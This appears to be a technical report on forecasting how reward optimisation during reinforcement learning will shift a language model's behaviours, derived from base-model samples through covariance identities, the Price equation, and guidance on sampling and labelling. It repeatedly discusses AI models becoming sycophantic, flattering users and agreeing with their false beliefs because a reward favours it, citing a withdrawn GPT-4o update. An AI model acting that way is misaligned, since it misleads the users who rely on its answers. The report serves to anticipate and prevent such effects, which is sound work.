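# Estimating how reward optimisation will change a model's behaviour from base-model samples

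## What is forecast, and from what

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training on a large body of text teaches it to continue text, and supervised fine-tuning on written demonstrations teaches it to answer as an assistant would. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring rule called the reward rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Developers choose a reward to encourage something such as correct answers or user satisfaction, but any other property that correlates with high scores also tends to become more common.

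The aim is to forecast which behaviours will become more common, and by how much, when a model is trained on a given reward. A developer can get part of the answer before training by sampling responses from the current model, scoring them with the reward and checking which properties the high-scoring responses share.

Two episodes at OpenAI show why it would be useful to predict how a reward will change a model's behaviour. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and it withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that blames several changes in combination. One was an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift. In the other episode, OpenAI's models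 began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces much of this to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. When staff compared outputs to the same problem with and without the creature words, this reward scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

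That comparison is nearly a forecast. OpenAI ran it on outputs generated during training, and only after users had noticed the habit. The same comparison on samples drawn before that training would have given a warning, but only if someone had thought to check for mentions of goblins, because a forecast covers only the properties the forecaster chooses to examine. Reflection, the developer of the Beam models, did the exercise in advance. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the fine-tuned model as a useful guide to later behaviour, but adds that the frequency of a behaviour "can change dramatically through RL". Before the first reinforcement learning update, the team therefore measured how common each behaviour was and how the reward scored it against the alternatives. It used the predictions to design filters and reward changes that would reduce template-heavy answers and needless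 markdown.

### The basic terms

A prompt, x, is whatever the model receives, such as a single question or a whole conversation so far. A response, y, is the text it returns. A policy, π(y|x), is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, so a language model is a policy. The base model, π0, is the policy before the reward optimisation in question. It may have been only pre-trained, or also fine-tuned on demonstrations. Many papers call it the reference policy.

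The reward, r(x, y), is a number assigned to a prompt x and a response y. A unit test or a proof checker can supply it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes this training. Annotators see two responses to one prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit the responses' scores, r₁ and r₂, so that the probability of picking y₁ over y₂ equals 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). Only the difference between the scores enters this formula, so the comparisons cannot fix the reward's zero point, which could differ from prompt to prompt.

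A feature, f(x, y), is any measurable property of a response y to a prompt x, such as its length in words, the presence of the word "goblin", or agreement with a user's false belief. A yes-or-no feature takes the value 1 or 0, and its average is the prevalence p, the share of responses that show it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which supplies much of the theory here, takes agreement with a false belief as its main case. The quantity to forecast is the mean of f under the trained policy minus its mean under the base model, averaged over some set of prompts. The reward is a separate function from f and can shift a feature it has no term for, as a reward for playfulness did with the use of "goblin".

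One more quantity measures how far a policy has moved. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of π from π0 on a prompt x is

KL(π ‖ π0) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π.

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the base model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical, positive otherwise, and infinite if π can produce a response that π0 cannot.

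### The objective and its optimum

Suppose a developer asked for nothing except the highest expected reward. The best policy would then put all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would follow even from a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because expected reward places no value on variety. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the base model. For each prompt, the objective becomes

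maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π0),

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π. The number β is the tilt strength. A small β makes departures from the base model expensive, and a large β makes them cheap.

This problem has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Both terms are averages over responses drawn from π, so the objective equals

−(1/β) · E_π[log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x) − β r(x, y)].

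Now define a new distribution by multiplying each base probability by exp(βr) and rescaling:

π_β(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π0(y|x) · exp(β r(x, y)) over all responses to x, which is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log π0 + βr = log π_β + log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

(1/β) · log Z(x) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_β).

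The first term does not depend on the policy π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals the tilted distribution π_β, so the maximum is at π = π_β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the same derivation for a policy that can take any form, which is a strong assumption.

For two responses to the same prompt with rewards r₁ and r₂, the tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(β(r₁ − r₂)). At β = 1, a response that scores one point above another becomes about 2.72 times as likely relative to it as before. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change these ratios, so the optimum stays the same, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in a lemma. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore does not matter, and one can subtract each prompt's mean reward before any other calculation.

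The formula depends on β and the reward r only through their product βr, so doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as doubling β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how widely the rewards vary.

The tilt also multiplies each response's base-model probability, so a response the base model never gives stays at probability zero. Reflection met a practical version of this problem with Beam, which at first rarely declined to answer questions beyond its knowledge. Reflection added examples of declining to the fine-tuning data because, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* puts it, "the behavior must be present before RL can reinforce it".

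Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior, exp(βr) as the evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. This reading is useful for forecasting because it separates the objective's target distribution from how well a training algorithm reaches it. Base-model samples and their rewards provide information about the target, but much less about the algorithm.

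The literature uses β in two opposite senses, and mixing them up can easily make a forecast badly wrong. In this report, β is the inverse of the coefficient on the KL penalty, as in Shapira and colleagues. Rafailov and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use β for the coefficient itself, so their exponent is r/β and a larger β means weaker optimisation. The default of 0.1 in *Direct Preference Optimization* is therefore a tilt strength of 10 here, and the 0.5 it uses for summarisation is a tilt strength of 2. Liu and colleagues call the coefficient τ and use β for an annotator's reliability.

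### Best-of-n

A developer can also optimise against a reward without changing the model. In best-of-n selection, one draws n responses from the base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. The distribution of returned responses is a new policy. At n = 1 this policy is the base model, and a larger n increases both the reward and the drift from the base model, so n plays roughly the same role as β in the KL-regularised objective. Beirami and colleagues derive the new policy's probabilities on the assumption that no two responses tie. They note that their expression extends to any real n of 1 or more, although it is less clear how one would draw samples when n is not a whole number. Developers use the method in practice. The developers of Llama 2, for example, fine-tuned their model on responses chosen this way.

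Best-of-n is also a good test case for forecasting because it leaves less room for error. It too reweights the base model, using a formula based on each response's rank. Shapira and colleagues stress that this formula describes the selection procedure exactly. The tilted distribution, by contrast, describes only the ideal end point of a training run.

### Weak optimisation, and three approximations

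The simplest forecasts assume that the optimisation is weak. When βr is close to zero, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the tilt multiplies each probability by a nearly linear function of the reward. The shift in a feature is then roughly β times the covariance of the feature and the reward under the base model. This product is called the first-order effect because it leaves out terms in β² and higher powers, which vanish faster than β as β shrinks.

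The straight line quickly becomes inaccurate as βr moves away from 0. At βr = 0.1 the true multiplier is 1.105 and the line gives 1.1. At βr = 1 they are 2.72 and 2. At βr = −1.5 the true multiplier is 0.22 and the line gives −0.5, but a weight on a probability cannot be negative. Weak optimisation therefore means that β times the spread of the rewards (measured from each prompt's mean) is well below 1. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the average covariance is positive, the feature increases for every β up to some threshold. The theorem does not give the size of the threshold, and beyond it a few responses with very high rewards can make the feature decrease instead.

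This simplest kind of forecast combines three approximations. It uses a finite set of samples to approximate the base model's full distribution, the tilted distribution to approximate the policy that training will produce, and a linear formula to approximate the tilt.

The three sources of error in the forecast have different remedies. Drawing more samples gives a more accurate estimate of the base model's behaviour but does not reduce the error from the linear formula. Weighting each sample directly by exp(βr) avoids that formula, though large weights increase the sampling error. Neither step brings the trained policy closer to the tilted distribution.

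Shapira and colleagues state that their analysis assumes a reward model fitted to unlimited data and exact optimisation of the objective. The first assumption concerns only where the reward came from, so a forecaster who scores the samples with the same reward that training will use can ignore it. The second still applies, and real training runs miss the optimum for several reasons. One is that the derivation treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so changing its answers to one prompt can also change its answers to others. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only under the Nerdy system prompt, yet during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt.

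### Eight responses to one prompt

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt and the base model writes eight responses. The feature is agreement with the belief. The responses are in order of reward, and a 1 marks each one that agrees.

| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward r | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
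| Feature f | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the eight responses agree with the user, so the prevalence of agreement is 0.375. The rewards have a mean of 0, which loses no generality because a constant added to all of them would cancel. Until the number of samples matters, we can treat these eight as everything the base model would ever write for this prompt, each with probability 1/8. The numbers are invented, and chosen so that reward doesn't perfectly track agreement. The highest-scoring response agrees with the user, but so does one that scores below average, and the second-highest does not.

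## The covariance between a feature and the reward

Three of the eight base-model responses agree with the user's false belief, a prevalence of 37.5%. The tilted distribution gives the same responses different weights, so the new prevalence is a weighted average of the same 0s and 1s. At β = 1, the three agreeing responses have weights of exp(−0.3), exp(0.4) and exp(0.9), which sum to 4.69. All eight weights sum to 9.66, so the new prevalence is 4.69/9.66, or 48.6%.

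### The exact shift

The same calculation works for any feature. Fix a prompt, and write E₀ for an average over responses from the base model and E_β for an average over the tilted distribution. Since the tilt multiplies each base probability by exp(βr)/Z,

E_β[f] = E₀[f · exp(βr)] / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(βr)].

Subtracting E₀[f] from both sides, and putting everything on the right over Z, gives

E_β[f] − E₀[f] = (E₀[f · exp(βr)] − E₀[f] · E₀[exp(βr)]) / Z.

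The numerator is the mean of a product minus the product of the means, which is the definition of a covariance. So

shift in f = Cov(f, exp(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken under the base model. Shapira and colleagues prove this as their first theorem, for any bounded feature and any positive β. For the eight responses at β = 1, the covariance is 0.134 and Z is 1.208, so the shift is 0.111, which takes the prevalence from 0.375 to 0.486 as before.

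A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when its covariance with exp(βr) is positive. The sign of its covariance with r can differ, because the exponential gives far more weight to the highest rewards.

The feature can be any number, including a second reward. For example, *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) tilts a base model by a surrogate reward and uses the identity to express the resulting gain in the reward of interest as the covariance between that reward and the tilt's weights.

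### The first-order effect

One can derive the first-order effect, β · Cov(f, r), by asking how each response's probability changes as β grows. The logarithm of the tilted probability is log π0 + βr − log Z. Its rate of change with β is r minus the rate of change of log Z, and the latter works out to the current mean reward, E_β[r]. Hence

dπ_β/dβ = π_β · (r − E_β[r]),

a relation that *BRAT* (2026), a paper on repeated passes of post-training, also uses. A response gains probability when its reward is above the current average and loses it when its reward is below. Multiplying by f and summing over responses gives the rate of change of the feature's mean:

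d/dβ E_β[f] = Cov_β(f, r),

where the subscript means that the covariance is under the tilted distribution. At β = 0 the tilted distribution is the base model, so for a small β

shift in f ≈ β · Cov(f, r).

In the example the mean reward is zero, so the covariance is the average of f times r, which is (−0.3 + 0.4 + 0.9)/8 = 0.125. At β = 1 the formula predicts a prevalence of 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.50, slightly above the exact 0.486.

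If the covariance is negative, the same reasoning guarantees that the feature's expected value falls for small enough β. The argument also holds when the signal driving the update is not a reward. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to that text. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, at a given token, the initial rate of change in expected reward is the covariance between the reward and the log-ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. When that covariance is negative, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher but lowers its expected reward.

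If f is the reward itself, the covariance becomes the variance of the reward, so the mean reward rises by about β · Var(r). If f is −log π0(y|x), its mean is the entropy of the base model, a measure of how varied the responses are. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the corresponding change in entropy, which is about −β · Cov(log π0, r) in the notation used here. Responses therefore become less varied if those the base model was already likely to write tend to get higher rewards, and more varied if they tend to get lower ones.

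The first-order effect also stays the same under some changes to the training objective. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, studies a general reinforcement learning problem with a large KL coefficient T, which corresponds to 1/β. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence, or measuring it on different states, changes the results only by terms of order 1/T². The regularised optimum also matches one step of natural policy gradient with learning rate 1/T, to the same accuracy. Natural gradient methods measure the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than by how much the network's parameters change, as ordinary gradient methods do. Ollivier adds that it is unclear how far the large-T approximation extends in practice.

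### The second-order term

The first-order formula treats the covariance as if it stayed the same while β increases. In fact the tilt changes the distribution, and the covariance changes with it. Each probability changes at the rate π_β · (r − E_β[r]), so differentiating the covariance brings in another factor of r minus its mean:

d/dβ Cov_β(f, r) = E_β[(f − mean f)(r − mean r)²].

The two means also move as β grows, but their contributions vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero. Evaluating this at β = 0 gives the next term in the series:

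shift in f ≈ β · Cov(f, r) + (β²/2) · E₀[(f − mean f)(r − mean r)²].

As a check, when f equals r, the expectation becomes the third central moment of the reward. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) finds that the reward's variance changes at this same rate under a tilt.

The second-order term is positive when the feature is more common among responses with very high or very low rewards, and negative when it is more common among those with middling rewards. For the eight responses the expectation is −0.025, so the term is −0.0125β². It is negative largely because the two worst responses both lack the feature. Agreement becomes more common as the tilt removes them, but this gain stops once they are gone.

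| β | First order | First and second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.486 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.675 | 0.687 |
| 6 | 1.125 | 0.675 | 0.770 |

At β = 6 the first-order formula predicts that 112.5% of responses will agree with the user. Adding the second-order term makes the prediction much more accurate up to β = 4, but the new prediction peaks at β = 5 and then falls, while the true prevalence keeps rising. The second-order term is probably more useful as a warning than as a correction, because when it is a sizeable fraction of the first-order effect, the higher-order terms are unlikely to be negligible.

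Some of the error comes from using β to measure how far the policy has moved. The same paper on logit bias proves that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model equals the integral of t · Var_t(r) for t from 0 to β, where Var_t is the variance at tilt strength t. For a small β this is about β² · Var(r)/2. Solving for β and substituting gives

shift in f ≈ √(2 · KL) · Cov(f, r) / (standard deviation of r).

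*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a gain of this form to compare policy updates that share one small KL budget. This version does not depend on the units of the reward. It is also more accurate in the example, because the tilt narrows the spread of rewards here, which slows the growth of both the KL divergence and the feature's prevalence. At β = 2 the divergence is 0.48 nats, and the formula predicts a prevalence of 0.564. The exact value is 0.570, and the first-order prediction is 0.625. A forecaster can use this version only when the divergence is known or planned in advance.

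### Yes-or-no features

For a feature that is either present or absent, the covariance splits into parts with a plain meaning. Let r̄₁ be the mean reward of responses with the feature and r̄₀ the mean reward of those without it. Then E₀[fr] = p · r̄₁, and the overall mean reward is p · r̄₁ + (1 − p) · r̄₀. Substituting these into the definition of the covariance leaves

Cov(f, r) = p(1 − p) · d, where d = r̄₁ − r̄₀,

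and so

shift in prevalence ≈ β · p(1 − p) · d.

In the example, the agreeing responses have a mean reward of 0.333 and the others −0.2. The reward gap d is 0.533, so the covariance is again 0.375 × 0.625 × 0.533 = 0.125.

The gap d measures how much the reward favours responses with the feature, and its sign determines the direction of the shift while β is small. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the feature, which is small when p is near 0 or 1. The tilt increases prevalence by moving probability from responses without the feature to responses with it, so a small β has little effect when either kind of response is rare.

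Suppose βd = 0.5. The predicted increase is 12.5 percentage points for a feature that starts at 50%, 4.5 points from 10%, and only 0.5 points from 1% or 99%. The increase from 1% is small in absolute terms, but it makes the feature about 50% more common. If such increases compound, they can eventually produce a large change that the linear formula does not predict.

Shapira and colleagues infer from the factor p(1 − p) that a base model which is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, will show essentially no amplification of sycophancy. That is right for a weak tilt. For a strong one it needs a qualification, which the exact result for yes-or-no features makes clear:

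shift in prevalence = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the mean of exp(βr) among responses with the feature, and m₀ is the mean among responses without it. The ratio (m₁ − m₀)/Z can grow almost as large as 1/p, which would cancel the small factor in front. A confident model therefore changes less under a given amount of optimisation, but more optimisation can still change it substantially unless p is exactly zero.

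### Where the straight line fails

The exact result is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a response has the feature divided by the probability that it does not. The tilt multiplies the total probability of responses with the feature by m₁/Z and that of the others by m₀/Z, so

new odds = old odds × m₁/m₀.

If the rewards in each group are normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, the group's mean of exp(βr) is exp(βμ + β²v/2). When the two groups have the same variance, the β²v/2 term cancels in the ratio, so m₁/m₀ = exp(βd). The log-odds of the feature then shift by exactly βd, however large β is.

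For a feature with p = 0.10 and d = 0.5, the linear formula predicts a prevalence of 14.5% at β = 1. The exact answer is 15.5%, a difference few developers would care about. At β = 4, the linear formula predicts 28% and the exact answer is 45%. The linear forecast is too low because p(1 − p) grows from 0.09 to almost 0.25 as the feature becomes more common, while the formula keeps it at 0.09. The error can be larger for a rarer feature. With p = 0.001 and βd = 6.9, the linear formula predicts 0.8% and the exact answer is 50%.

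Unequal variances can do worse damage, because they can reverse the direction of the shift. With variance v₁ among responses with the feature and v₀ among those without,

shift in log-odds = βd + β²(v₁ − v₀)/2.

Suppose responses with a feature get slightly lower rewards on average, with d = −0.2, but their rewards vary more, with v₁ = 1.5 and v₀ = 1.0. The shift in log-odds is −0.2β + 0.25β², which is negative for β between 0 and 0.8 and positive above 0.8. If the feature starts at 10%, it falls to 9.6% at β = 0.4, returns to 10% at β = 0.8 and reaches 16.8% at β = 2, where the linear formula predicts 6.4%. The feature becomes more common at high β because a strong tilt mostly selects from the top of the reward distribution, and the more variable group has more responses there even though its average is lower.

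Shapira and colleagues also give a counterexample that doesn't rely on the normal distribution. Every response with the feature has a reward of 1. A response without it usually has a reward of 0, but with a small probability η it has a reward of R, which is larger than 1. If R = 5 and η = 0.01, the mean reward is 1 with the feature and only 0.05 without it. As β increases from 0, the feature at first becomes more common. But the rare responses with a reward of 5 gain weight much faster than the others, and once β exceeds about 1.04, the feature is less common than it was in the base model. The reversal depends entirely on these rare responses, which make up 1% of the responses without the feature, and a modest sample could easily contain none of them.

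Some rewards rule out this kind of reversal. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Then exp(βr) equals 1 + (e^β − 1) · r exactly, and the shift becomes

(e^β − 1) · Cov(f, r) / Z.

Every factor except the covariance is positive, so on any one prompt the sign of the covariance gives the direction of the shift at every β, though the size of the shift still departs from the straight line. But for rewards with many levels, such as those reward models produce, the sign is reliable only when optimisation is weak.

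### Why the covariance is taken within each prompt

Everything so far concerns a single prompt. For a set of prompts, the forecast is the average of the shifts on each one, which at first order is β times the average within-prompt covariance. Pooling all the responses and computing a single covariance can give the wrong sign.

Consider two equally common prompts. On both of them, responses with the feature score one point less than responses without it.

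| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of the feature | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward with the feature | 3 | 0 |
| Reward without the feature | 4 | 1 |
| Covariance within the prompt | −0.16 | −0.16 |

The average covariance is −0.16, so at β = 0.5 the forecast is that average prevalence falls from 0.50 to 0.42. The exact answer is also 0.42. In the pooled data, responses with the feature have a mean reward of 2.4, and those without it 1.6. The pooled covariance is +0.20, so the forecast from it would be a rise to 0.60. It is positive only because prompt A has both higher rewards and more of the feature.

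The law of total covariance explains the difference by splitting the pooled covariance into the average covariance within prompts, −0.16, and the covariance between the prompts' mean rewards and their prevalences, +0.36. Only the within-prompt part matters for the shift, because the tilted probabilities add up to one for each prompt separately. The optimisation therefore cannot move probability from responses to prompt B to responses to prompt A.

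The zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, which leads to the same conclusion. Adding 10 to every reward for prompt A would not change the optimum or the within-prompt covariances, but it would increase the pooled covariance from 0.20 to 1.70. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward before pooling removes the problem.

The factor p(1 − p) also has to be calculated separately for each prompt. A feature with an average prevalence of 50% might appear in half of the responses to every prompt, or in every response to half the prompts and in no response to the others. In the second case, p(1 − p) is zero on every prompt, so the tilt cannot change the feature's prevalence. Applying the formula to the average prevalence would instead predict the largest possible change.

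### Correlation is enough

The derivation doesn't require the reward to depend on the feature. The tilt reweights whole responses, so when one property makes a response more probable, all of that response's other properties gain weight too.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the base model is right half the time. It uses numbered steps in 60% of its correct answers and 30% of its incorrect ones, which is 45% of all its answers. The verifier checks only the final answer, so numbering the steps in a response would not change its score. The covariance between numbered steps and reward is still 0.60 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.075. At β = 1, the first-order forecast for the share of answers with numbered steps after optimisation is 52.5%, and the exact value is 51.9%.

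The raw covariance between numbered steps and the reward is the quantity to use for forecasting the tilted distribution. A researcher used to asking about causes might control for correctness first. The adjusted effect is zero, because the reward is the same with or without numbered steps among correct answers, and likewise among incorrect ones. Zero is the right answer to whether numbered steps themselves raise the reward, but it is the wrong forecast of how common they will be in the tilted distribution.

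Under strong optimisation, a feature that is only correlated with reward can behave differently from one that is rewarded directly. In this example, the tilt never changes the share of correct answers that use numbered steps, so the feature's prevalence cannot rise above 60%, however large β becomes. If the reward also favoured numbered steps, their prevalence could approach 100%. A real training algorithm updates a network's weights rather than reweighting a list of responses, so it might also learn to give correct answers without picking up the habit of numbering steps.

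### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have known the exact identity for decades as part of the Price equation, which George Price derived to describe how the average of a trait changes from one population to the next. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

change in mean trait = Cov(w, z) + E[w · Δz].

Here z is an individual's trait and w is its relative fitness, which is its share of the new population divided by its share of the old one. The covariance is the effect of selection. The remaining term covers differences between parents and their offspring.

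The Price equation gives the result for language models if each response is treated as an individual and the feature as its trait. The tilted distribution multiplies a response's share by exp(βr)/Z, so this factor is the response's relative fitness. The text of a response does not change when its probability does, so Δz is zero and only Cov(f, exp(βr))/Z remains. *The Price equation program* (Frank, 2018) treats Bayesian updating as a special case in the same way, with the normalised likelihood as the relative fitness. This fits the reading of the tilt as a Bayesian posterior.

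The closest biological counterpart may be selection without reproduction. *The ‘algebra of evolution’* applies the identity to one episode of selection on body mass within a single generation of a wild bird population. The surviving birds are a reweighted version of the original population, much as the tilted distribution is of the base model.

Biologists disagree about how informative the equation is. Critics whom Gardner cites call it correct but vacuous, since it follows from definitions alone. Gardner agrees that it does not predict what a population will do, but defends it as a general definition of selection. Biologists usually measure fitness after selection has happened, whereas a developer who already has the reward knows βr before training and can use the identity to forecast at least the tilted distribution.

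Gardner also describes how biologists use the law of total covariance to divide selection into a part within groups and a part between groups. The between-group part matters in biology because a successful group can contribute more offspring to the next generation. In the forecast, the groups are prompts, which do not become more common when their responses score well. The developer decides how often each prompt appears, so the forecast leaves out the between-group part.

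## Drawing the samples, scoring them and labelling the features

The formulas for the shift use the reward and feature value of each sampled response, with responses grouped by prompt. The covariance describes only the model, prompts and reward used to compute it, so the sampling and scoring should match the planned training run as closely as possible.

### Sampling from the starting checkpoint

The samples should come from the exact checkpoint (saved copy of the model's weights) from which training will start, because even a slightly earlier one may show a feature more or less often. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) creates such differences deliberately. Before reinforcement learning, it fine-tunes one copy of a model to produce a target behaviour more often and another copy on the opposite objective, to test the same reward at different starting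 prevalences. A forecaster who samples before the last round of fine-tuning may introduce a similar difference by accident.

The samples should be answers to the training prompts, in the proportions that training will use, because the choice of prompts can affect whether answers become shorter or longer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a base model's answers averaged 668 tokens on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts. They averaged 400 tokens after training with a reward model on maths prompts, and 729 after training on chat prompts.

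The reward gap can also depend on the prompts. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) rewrote responses to add or remove a list and scored both versions with Skywork-V2-8B, a public reward model. Adding a list raised the reward by 0.02 (indistinguishable from zero) on a broad mixture of prompts and by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

The system prompt and formatting are also part of the prompt. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Chunky Post-Training* that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such failures to surface cues the model has learned to associate with a behaviour. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rates only slightly, so a small paraphrase probably matters less than a missing system prompt. If training will vary the system prompt or formatting,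 the samples should vary them in the same way. Reflection, for instance, attached one of ten developer messages to each of Beam's factual questions. It also discarded questions on which every response earned the same reward, so a forecast for that run should use the remaining questions.

Temperature is easy to get wrong because many tools default to a value below 1. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a feature depends entirely on the first word, and the model gives "Yes" a 10% probability and "No" a 90% probability. At temperature T, the odds of "Yes" are (1/9)^(1/T). The last column of the table gives the first-order forecast for βd = 0.5, assuming the reward gap stays the same.

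| Temperature | Prevalence of "Yes" | Forecast rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 4.2% | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 4.5 |
| 1.3 | 15.6% | 6.6 |

If training draws samples at temperature 1, a forecast from samples drawn at 0.7 would predict less than half the correct rise. The prevalence alone isn't enough to work out the correction. Suppose six openings with the feature each have a probability of 10%, and one opening without it has the other 40%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the feature's prevalence from 60% to 27%, because it favours the most likely single opening, which lacks the feature.

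A sampling length limit below the one used in training cuts off long responses, which removes features that tend to come at the end and may turn a correct answer into a failure. For reasoning models, the amount of reasoning also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that, before reinforcement learning, 41% of the test questions the model declined to answer at low reasoning effort became wrong answers at high effort. Forecasting how often Beam will decline therefore requires samples at the effort levels used in training.

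Reflection based its predictions on a few dozen scored groups of responses. Shapira and colleagues drew 128 responses per prompt, but they instructed the model to agree with the user in half of them and to correct the user in the other half. Their samples can therefore be used to estimate the reward gap between agreeing and correcting, but not how often the model does either without instruction.

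### Scoring with the whole reward

The reward in the formulas is the number that training will use, after every adjustment. A substitute reward model can get even the sign of a feature's effect wrong. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) compares responses with similar content that do or don't contain the keyword "AI". The reward model under study gave mean scores of 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it, while the four external reward models scored the responses with the keyword lower on average.

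Length terms are perhaps the adjustment a forecaster is most likely to forget. *How2Everything* (2026) trains models to write step-by-step procedures, with and without a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. Leaving out the length reward raised average output from 98 to 130 tokens for one model and from 97 to 149 for a larger one. A forecaster who left this term out when scoring samples for a run that uses it would be forecasting a different run.

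A length cap can reverse the forecast even for a feature that isn't defined by length. *SIRI* (2025) uses a reward of 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model checks its working in some responses, and 80% of those are correct, compared with 60% of the others. A reward for correctness alone then gives checking a gap of +0.20. Now suppose that half of the checked responses and 10% of the others reach their answer only after the cap, regardless of whether the answer is right. The mean rewards become 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the gap is −0.14.

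A penalty for wrongly formatted responses can have a large effect even if few responses incur it. The reward in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) multiplies an answer score by a length score, both between 0 and 1, but gives −2 to any response in the wrong format. If 5% of responses are in the wrong format and the rest average 0.5, the penalty contributes more to the variance of the reward than differences in answer quality could. Any feature that tends to occur in wrongly formatted responses would then have a large negative covariance with the reward.

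Other rules also change which responses score well. If training clips rewards at 5, responses with raw scores of 6 and 9 count as equal. Reflection scored a response 1 on its tool-use tasks only if it passed every criterion. A forecaster who instead scored the share of criteria passed might predict that a habit would spread if it helped with nine criteria but always failed the tenth. The KL penalty is the one term to leave out, because the tilt already accounts for it.

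Shapira and colleagues format every input with the reward model's official chat template and subtract each prompt's mean reward. They do not divide by the standard deviation before computing exp(βr), so that β means the same thing on every prompt. This is the right choice unless training rescales the rewards, as GRPO does by normalising them within each group of responses to one prompt.

### Labelling the features

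A rule is the best labeller when it can detect the feature. A text search for "goblin", for example, takes almost no compute, and anyone can repeat it. A trained classifier can handle features that vary in wording, but it needs labelled examples. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to decide whether a response has the feature. It can label features such as agreement with a false belief from a description alone. It will make mistakes, but one can work out their effect on the forecast.

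Let f be the true feature and g the label, both 0 or 1. Sensitivity is the probability that g = 1 when f = 1, and specificity is the probability that g = 0 when f = 0. Both cases fit into one line:

P(g = 1 | f) = (1 − specificity) + J · f, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Now suppose that the labelling errors are independent of the reward among responses with the same true value of f. The constant 1 − specificity then adds nothing to a covariance, so the covariance of g with any function of the reward is J times that of f. Choosing exp(βr) as the function and dividing by Z gives

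measured shift = J · true shift.

This result is exact at every β. A perfect labeller has J = 1, and one whose labels are unrelated to the feature has J = 0. Errors of this kind make the forecast too small without changing its direction, provided that J is positive, and dividing by J corrects it. If J differs between prompts, each prompt needs its own correction. The prevalence also needs the constant removed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the usual formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

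p = (measured prevalence + specificity − 1) / J.

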